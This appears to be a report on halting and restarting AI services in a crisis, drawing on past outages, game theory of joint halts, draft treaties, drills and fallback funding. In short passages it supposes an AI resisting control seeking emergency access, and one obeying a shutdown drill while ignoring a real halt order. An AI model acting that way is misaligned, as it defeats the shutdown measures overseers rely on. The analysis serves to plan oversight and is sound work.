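CrowdStrike's software runs in the core of Windows and watches for intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that made the software look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st item, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

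CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected machines that hadn't received them yet, but many of the others crashed again before they could download a correction. heise online's *CrowdStrike outages* attributes much of the damage to the need for physical access to each affected device. If half of the 8.5 million affected devices took 15 minutes each, the repairs would have taken more than a million hours of work. Microsoft released a USB tool that automated the steps, but somebody still had to plug it into each device.

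CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Its detection rules skipped those stages because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. The company now sends new rules to a small group first, then extends or withdraws the release.

Going back to the old version can also make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders. The code reused a marker that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003, and a 2005 change had disabled the count that made the function stop buying or selling. A technician missed one server, which still had Power Peg, and nobody checked the work.

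On 1 August, orders carrying the marker reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, and the eighth sent orders to the market without stopping. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, so marked orders activated Power Peg there too. According to the US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

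Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the trading programme it was written for did not start until 1 August, so the early stages probably tested little. The company also had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it first would have given staff time to find out what the old code did.

An AI deployer could make the same mistake when it returns to an earlier model. Suppose the hospital's supply agent receives orders with a field marked "approved". In the March version, the mark means someone has checked the price, but in the February version it lets the agent exceed its spending limit. If staff bring back February's agent and leave the ordering form unchanged, large orders will go through without a buyer reviewing them. Staff also need to restore February's instructions, forms and permissions.

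### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on retries | Keeps the load close to real demand | More brief faults reach users |
| Random delay before each retry | Prevents retries from arriving in waves | Users wait longer |
| Admission control (refusing requests early) | Keeps the queue short enough for replies to be useful | Some users get no service, perhaps for hours |
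| Small first releases with automatic rollback | Limits how many machines a bad change reaches | Urgent fixes arrive later |
| Independent repair tools | Engineers can work while the main system is down | A second network and more logins to protect |

Banning retries would cause many avoidable failures. If 1% of requests fail at random, a service with 800 requests a second has eight failures a second. Retrying each failed request once reduces that to about one every 12 seconds. Limiting retries to 10% of new requests keeps nearly all of this benefit, because the limit has no effect until more than 10% of requests fail.

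Random delays help only if they spread the work over a long enough period. If 100,000 extra requests are waiting and the service has spare capacity for 200 requests a second, clearing them takes at least 500 seconds. Spreading them over one minute would still overload the service.

Operators who use admission control must decide which requests to refuse. AWS held back background jobs so that requests someone was waiting on could go first. This would be a poor rule for AI agents, since an order for saline that an agent places overnight, with no one waiting, may matter more than a person's question to a chatbot.

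Independent repair access conflicts with security. Facebook's engineers concluded that the protections that slowed them down were worth keeping, because those protections guard against intruders every day and such outages should be rare. The conflict is greater after an adversarial AI incident, because a criminal or an AI resisting control would want emergency access. A provider could keep the emergency credentials offline and require two people to act together to use them.

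### Outages at AI providers

A circular dependency also delayed OpenAI's recovery from an outage on 11 December 2024. The company had installed monitoring software that made every machine in its clusters send demanding requests to Kubernetes, the system that manages the clusters. Kubernetes became overloaded in the largest clusters, and ChatGPT and the company's other services were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. Engineers soon knew the cause, but they needed Kubernetes to remove the software and couldn't access it because it was overloaded. They regained access by shrinking clusters, blocking some requests and adding capacity to Kubernetes. Some clusters then recovered slowly because many services tried to download files at the same time.

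The fault had not appeared in tests because it affected only clusters above a certain size. Cached DNS records also kept services working for about 20 minutes, so the installation continued while everything looked healthy. A provider that restarts agents in steps should therefore wait longer between steps than such records last.

In June 2025 a routine operating-system update disconnected many of OpenAI's model servers from the network and disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for websites, left many people unable to reach ChatGPT or Claude. After engineers replaced the file, waiting logins and retries overloaded the control panel that Cloudflare's customers use to manage their sites.

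An AI service can also be faulty while it is running. In August and September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. At the peak, Anthropic sent 16% of one model's requests to the wrong kind of server, and the company's own tests did not reveal the problem. Automatic rollback would not have helped, because it depends on a measurement that shows a fault.

### When a fleet of agents wakes at once

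None of these outages involved a million agents returning from a long halt. If they all try to sign in together and the sign-in service handles 5,000 a second, the last agent waits 200 seconds. If each agent gives up after 30 seconds and sends a new request, only the first 150,000 get in, because after that the service is always working through requests that agents have abandoned. If the provider instead lets 100,000 agents start signing in every 25 seconds, all of them are running in just over four minutes.

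Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry the same failure. If an agent's program, a reseller's gateway and the provider's own system each try a failing step up to four times, one request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. Only one layer should retry, and the others should pass the failure back. Deployers and resellers would have to agree on this with the provider, since none of them can see all three layers.

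Computing capacity may also be lower than usual just after a restart. Many providers briefly store the processed form of an agent's instructions and history so that the model doesn't have to process them again at each step. These copies expire during a halt. If an agent's first step then takes five times the usual computing, a provider that normally runs at 80% of capacity can restart only about a quarter of its agents at once. The rest must wait until the first group has rebuilt its copies.

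An agent may also resume an outdated plan. After three nights off, the supply agent could order gloves that a clerk has already bought. The AWS outage began with this kind of error. A delayed program checked once that its plan was the newest, but applied it much later, after another program had installed a newer one. The supply agent should therefore check current stock and orders immediately before each purchase, not just when it restarts.

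Old or artificial data can do similar damage. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight ran a disaster recovery test over a weekend. One of its trading desks was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Staff who test a repaired agent on last month's orders need to remove those orders before reconnecting it to real suppliers.

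### Using AI to restore services

Amazon and Microsoft now sell AI agents that investigate outages by reading activity logs and suggesting causes. If the engineers restarting a halted model rely on an assistant that uses the same model, the assistant will be unavailable too, just as Facebook's outage disabled the tools its engineers needed to fix it. A company could instead investigate with an open-weight model of its own, as Hugging Face did, and keep written procedures that people can follow without AI.

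A different risk is that an AI assistant working during the outage could make it worse. Knight's staff worsened their failure by trying a plausible fix on a live system, and an agent with the same permissions could try dozens in a minute. It would be safer to let the assistant read logs and propose repairs while a person approves each change. Approval takes time, but the engineers at AWS chose to work carefully because nobody had written a procedure for their situation, and an assistant that had learned from the company's existing procedures would not have found one either.

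## Agreements, drills and reserves to set up in advance

A provider can write a restart procedure on its own, but a coordinated halt requires other providers to stop too. If its rivals keep running, they take its customers, and much of the danger may move to their systems along with the work. Governments and companies therefore have to agree beforehand on when to stop, practise stopping, and decide who pays for the fallbacks.

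### Why nobody wants to halt alone

Suppose countries A and B both rely on AI systems with the same dangerous flaw. If both keep their systems running, each expects $5 billion of harm. If both halt, they avoid the harm but each loses $3 billion of work. If only A halts, it loses that $3 billion plus another $3 billion as customers move to B's providers. B's systems take over much of A's work, so each country still expects $4 billion of harm. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results in billions of dollars.

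| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | A −3, B −3 | A −10, B −1 |
| A continues | A −1, B −10 | A −5, B −5 |

Whatever B does, A loses less by continuing. If B halts, A loses $1 billion by continuing instead of $3 billion by halting, and if B continues, A loses $5 billion instead of $10 billion. B is in the same position, so both continue and lose $5 billion each, although a joint halt would have cost each of them only $3 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The problem is worse between two companies, because much of the harm falls on outsiders and the companies have less reason to avoid it.

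Competitors also gain faster from a halt to a model already in use than from a pause in development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. When a provider halts a deployed model, a customer's program may switch to a rival's within seconds.

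Even if A and B halt together, they can't easily stop everyone who runs a private copy of an open-weight model. If those copies can do the same harm as the halted models, the halt achieves very little.

### How an agreement changes the game

Suppose A and B agree to halt, and inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a country that secretly continues. A country that is caught loses $4 billion to sanctions. The expected cost of continuing while the other halts is then 1 + 0.8 × 4 = $4.2 billion, more than the $3 billion cost of halting, so A prefers to halt if B does. If the chance of being caught were below 50%, cheating would cost less than halting.

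Even with verification, A still does better by continuing if it expects B to continue. With these figures, and no sanctions when both continue, A should halt only if it thinks B is at least 81% likely to do the same. A shared trigger helps because both countries know in advance which event calls for a halt. Compensation would lower the threshold to 63% if a fund repaid the $3 billion a country loses in customers by halting alone.

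The first provider to restart after a halt can win customers from the others, so each has a reason to restart slightly earlier, perhaps before it has finished testing. A common restart date removes that reward if inspectors can spot an early return, but providers could reach the date without having repaired their models. It would be safer to agree on an earliest date for everyone, after which each system may return once it meets its restart criteria. Providers that repair their models quickly would still gain customers. Because this rewards false claims of repair as well as good work, someone other than the provider has to check that each system meets its criteria.

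Real countries differ more than A and B do. A country whose hospitals and banks use agents heavily loses more in a joint halt than one that barely uses them, and may want something in return for taking part.

### Draft agreements and the objections to them

Barnett and colleagues outline a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up" for a world where leaders act only after AI has done serious harm. Governments would first shut down the dangerous systems, then monitor AI chips worldwide and either switch them off or allow only work that inspectors have verified. Some of the tools are ready, such as records of chip shipments and inspections of data centres, but chips that report their own location are not. The researchers want governments to start tracking chips soon because the task gets harder each year.

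Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. The restrictions might last for decades. One condition for lifting them could be that researchers have succeeded for years in making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

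The treaty pauses AI development but leaves current AI services running. A halt also has to control inference, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would need more invasive measures. An inspector can tell from a data centre's power use that it has gone idle. But if a halt covers one model while others keep running on the same machines, the inspector has to find out which model is answering each request.

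Secrecy is a serious obstacle to an agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. For a short halt, a provider could let inspectors confirm that its machines are idle without showing them the weights.

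Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so their treaty relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as inspectors. It enforces compliance first through diplomacy and economic sanctions, which take weeks or months to have an effect, while a halt may last only days. The only penalty that works that fast is for the other side to restart its own systems, which would end the halt.

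Wilkinson and colleagues think governments will agree to little until a crisis forces them to, so they propose drafting agreements now for governments to sign when one comes. They point to the 2016 deal to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in refrigeration. Negotiators reached it relatively quickly because an American-led draft had been ready for years. A draft for AI would need fixed core obligations, optional parts to suit different crises, and existing bodies to enforce it.

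That approach suits the months after a crisis better than its first hours. A halt can't wait for governments to sign an agreement, so they would have to sign the core terms beforehand and leave only the decision to halt for the crisis itself. A crisis also may not bring countries together. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how governments in the COVID-19 pandemic disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another. Governments could respond the same way to an AI incident with a disputed cause.

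The Chatham House paper also proposes voluntary protocols that set out what each company would do in a crisis, though it describes the conditions for them as poor. Rivals that agree to stop selling a service at the same time might also break competition law, so they would want a government's approval first. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is probably the industry's nearest thing to a shared trigger for a halt, but it doesn't commit any company to stop.

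### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

No public agreement commits two governments to halt AI systems together. The closest arrangement is a planned channel between the US and China for warnings about AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set it up and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

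Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted in mid-November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the line or what would follow an alert.

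The two countries were competing hard at the same time. American officials kept chip export controls out of the talks about alerts, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

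Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi also called for closer coordination against AI security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

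A warning hotline between rival governments could make a joint halt more likely, because each side would know that the other had heard of the danger. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon. Sending an alert can also be dangerous. A government that describes a flaw in widely used software shows its rival how to attack every system not yet repaired. If it leaves out the details, the rival may suspect a trick to make it switch off its own systems.

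### What power companies learn from drills

Every two years the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, runs an exercise called GridEx. Over two days, staff at power companies respond to a simulated series of cyber and physical attacks without switching off real equipment, while executives and officials discuss the decisions they would face. About 250 organisations took part in 2023. Exercises like this are good at exposing unclear authority and conflicting plans, and participants meet the people they would have to call in an emergency.

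Weaknesses found in a drill still have to be fixed. After the GridEx power grid exercise in November 2019, the organisers recommended closer coordination between electricity and natural gas companies. In February 2021 a severe freeze hit Texas. Gas supplies fell and power stations lost fuel, while power cuts shut down some of the equipment that produced the gas. Early on 15 February the state's grid came within about four and a half minutes of total collapse, and operators saved it by cutting power to millions of people.

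If the grid had collapsed, Texas would have needed its black-start units to restore it, but the cold that threatened the grid had also impaired those units. Federal investigators found that most of the 28 units had an outage, reduced output or a failed start at some point during the freeze.

American reliability standards require a test of each black-start unit at least once every three years, including a start without outside power. A test on a mild day can show that the machinery works, but not that the unit will have fuel in a freeze. Similarly, a substitute AI model may pass every test under normal demand, then fail when thousands of other customers switch to it at once.

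### Breaking computing services on purpose

Some technology companies deliberately cause failures in their live systems to test them, a practice called fault injection or chaos engineering. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. The company later practised moving all its traffic out of an Amazon cloud region. When Amazon's DynamoDB database failed in one region in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these exercises.

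Facebook runs "storm" drills in which engineers take a data centre or a whole region offline. After the October 2021 outage, the engineers said the drills had taught them how to restore services without overloading them. But they had never practised losing the network that connects all the data centres. Tests can also cause outages, and a capacity check caused this one.

AI providers could start small, as these tests do. Engineers choose a limited group of machines, decide beforehand what would make them stop the test, and enlarge the group only after the previous test has gone well.

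### What a live AI drill would cost and reveal

The most ambitious proposal, in the campaign group ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, is to shut down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months and punish companies that don't comply. ControlAI compares this with the hourly test messages on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The British amendment on switching off data centres and AI models also included drills. Somani and colleagues more modestly recommend that developers regularly practise their own procedures for escalating an incident.

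There is no public record of providers running a coordinated live shutdown as a drill. The June suspension came closest, but nobody planned it as a test, and Fable 5 was too new for the suspension to reveal much about long-term dependence.

In the earlier invented example, a region's hospitals lose £1 million for each hour without their agents, so five minutes would cost about £83,000. Cleaning up after a hard stop could cost more (£400,000 in another example). Starting with a soft stop would avoid most of the cleanup, but then the drill wouldn't test a hard stop.

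In a drill that halts AI for five minutes, the restart is riskier than the halt, because a retry storm could cause an outage of several hours if the drill is badly prepared. If drills followed a fixed schedule, criminals would also know exactly when AI-based defences were off. Providers could take turns to avoid this, but they would then learn less about losing every model at once.

A five-minute drill can show whether the stop command reaches every agent and whether a supposedly independent backup stops too. It is too short to test most fallbacks, because many agents would simply wait and then resume, and no hospital ward would run out of saline in that time. Obedience in a drill also doesn't prove much about an AI system that resists control, since it could comply with the drill and ignore the real order.

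Smaller drills can answer some of the remaining questions.

| Drill | What it could reveal | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and companies talk through a halt | Unclear authority, missing contacts | Staff time |
| One hospital works a full day without agents | Lost skills, hidden dependence, slow fallbacks | Slower service at one site |
| A provider cuts off 1% of its customers for an hour | Failed stop commands, surges of retries | Disruption for those customers |
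| All providers stop for five minutes | Backups that share a model, overload on restart | A much wider outage |

The full-day drill at one hospital probably gives the most information for the risk involved. Neighbouring hospitals still have their agents and can take patients if something goes wrong, and managers can call off the drill. The drill should include a night shift, because the supply agent places its orders then.

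### Paying for reserves that usually sit idle

Black-start units rarely have to restart a grid, so grid operators pay their owners to keep them ready. PJM, which runs the grid for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, charged its customers roughly $70 million a year for this service in the early 2020s, or about $1 per person. If a unit fails its test, PJM stops paying for it until it passes.

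Reserves cost more when the buyer has few alternatives. In 2016 Britain's grid operator agreed to pay about £113 million to keep units at two old coal stations available for black starts over the following year. Coal stations were running less and closing, and the operator had few other stations ready to do the job.

An AI fallback is worth buying when

yearly cost < expected hours without AI each year × loss avoided per hour

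Suppose the region's hospitals lose £1 million for each hour without their agents, and trained clerks and reserved computing would prevent £600,000 of that loss at a cost of £2 million a year. This fallback pays for itself if the hospitals expect to be without their agents for more than about 3.3 hours a year. A three-day halt once every 20 years averages 3.6 hours a year, just above that threshold. The fallback also works during ordinary outages, so it could be worth buying even if no official ever orders a halt.

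A hospital or bank acting on its own will probably spend too little on fallbacks, since others share the benefit. In the earlier example, better fallbacks at banks also reduced logistics companies' losses. The law could require fallbacks, as it requires hospitals to have emergency power, or providers could fund them by adding a small charge to every customer's bill, as grid operators do. The charge makes sense for reserve computing, which any customer may need. Each deployer should handle its own staff training, because only the deployer knows the work.

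A provider could use its reserve computers to train new models and interrupt the training when a halt elsewhere sends it extra customers. The contract would have to specify how quickly the computers must be free, and someone would have to test whether the provider can free them in that time.

### Compensation for a mistaken halt

Most halts ordered on a small chance of serious harm will prove unnecessary. The public gets the protection, while providers and deployers bear much of the cost. Congress compensated the airlines after the 2001 airspace closure, but they had already begun laying off staff. If a compensation rule were agreed in advance, companies would have less reason to resist an order and would know which costs to record.

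British rules on bird flu are a useful model for compensating AI providers. The government pays farmers for healthy birds that it culls to stop an outbreak, but not for birds that are already diseased, so farmers who report an outbreak early lose less. Under a similar scheme, a provider that promptly reported a suspected fault could recover part of its losses, and one that hid the fault would get nothing.

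Deployers usually didn't cause the fault, so they have a stronger claim to compensation. A fund could cover their extra costs, such as overtime for clerks, up to a limit. It should pay in full only if the deployer had tested its fallback within the past year, because otherwise it would reward the organisations that prepared least.

Compensation could also make officials too reluctant to order a halt. An agency that had to pay for every false alarm from its own budget might wait while the harm spread, so the money should come from a separate fund.

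Foreign deployers are the hardest to compensate, because American taxpayers are unlikely to cover a Toronto hospital's losses from a halt ordered in Washington. Governments that agree on a shared trigger for a halt could settle in the same document who pays when one country's halt affects deployers in another.
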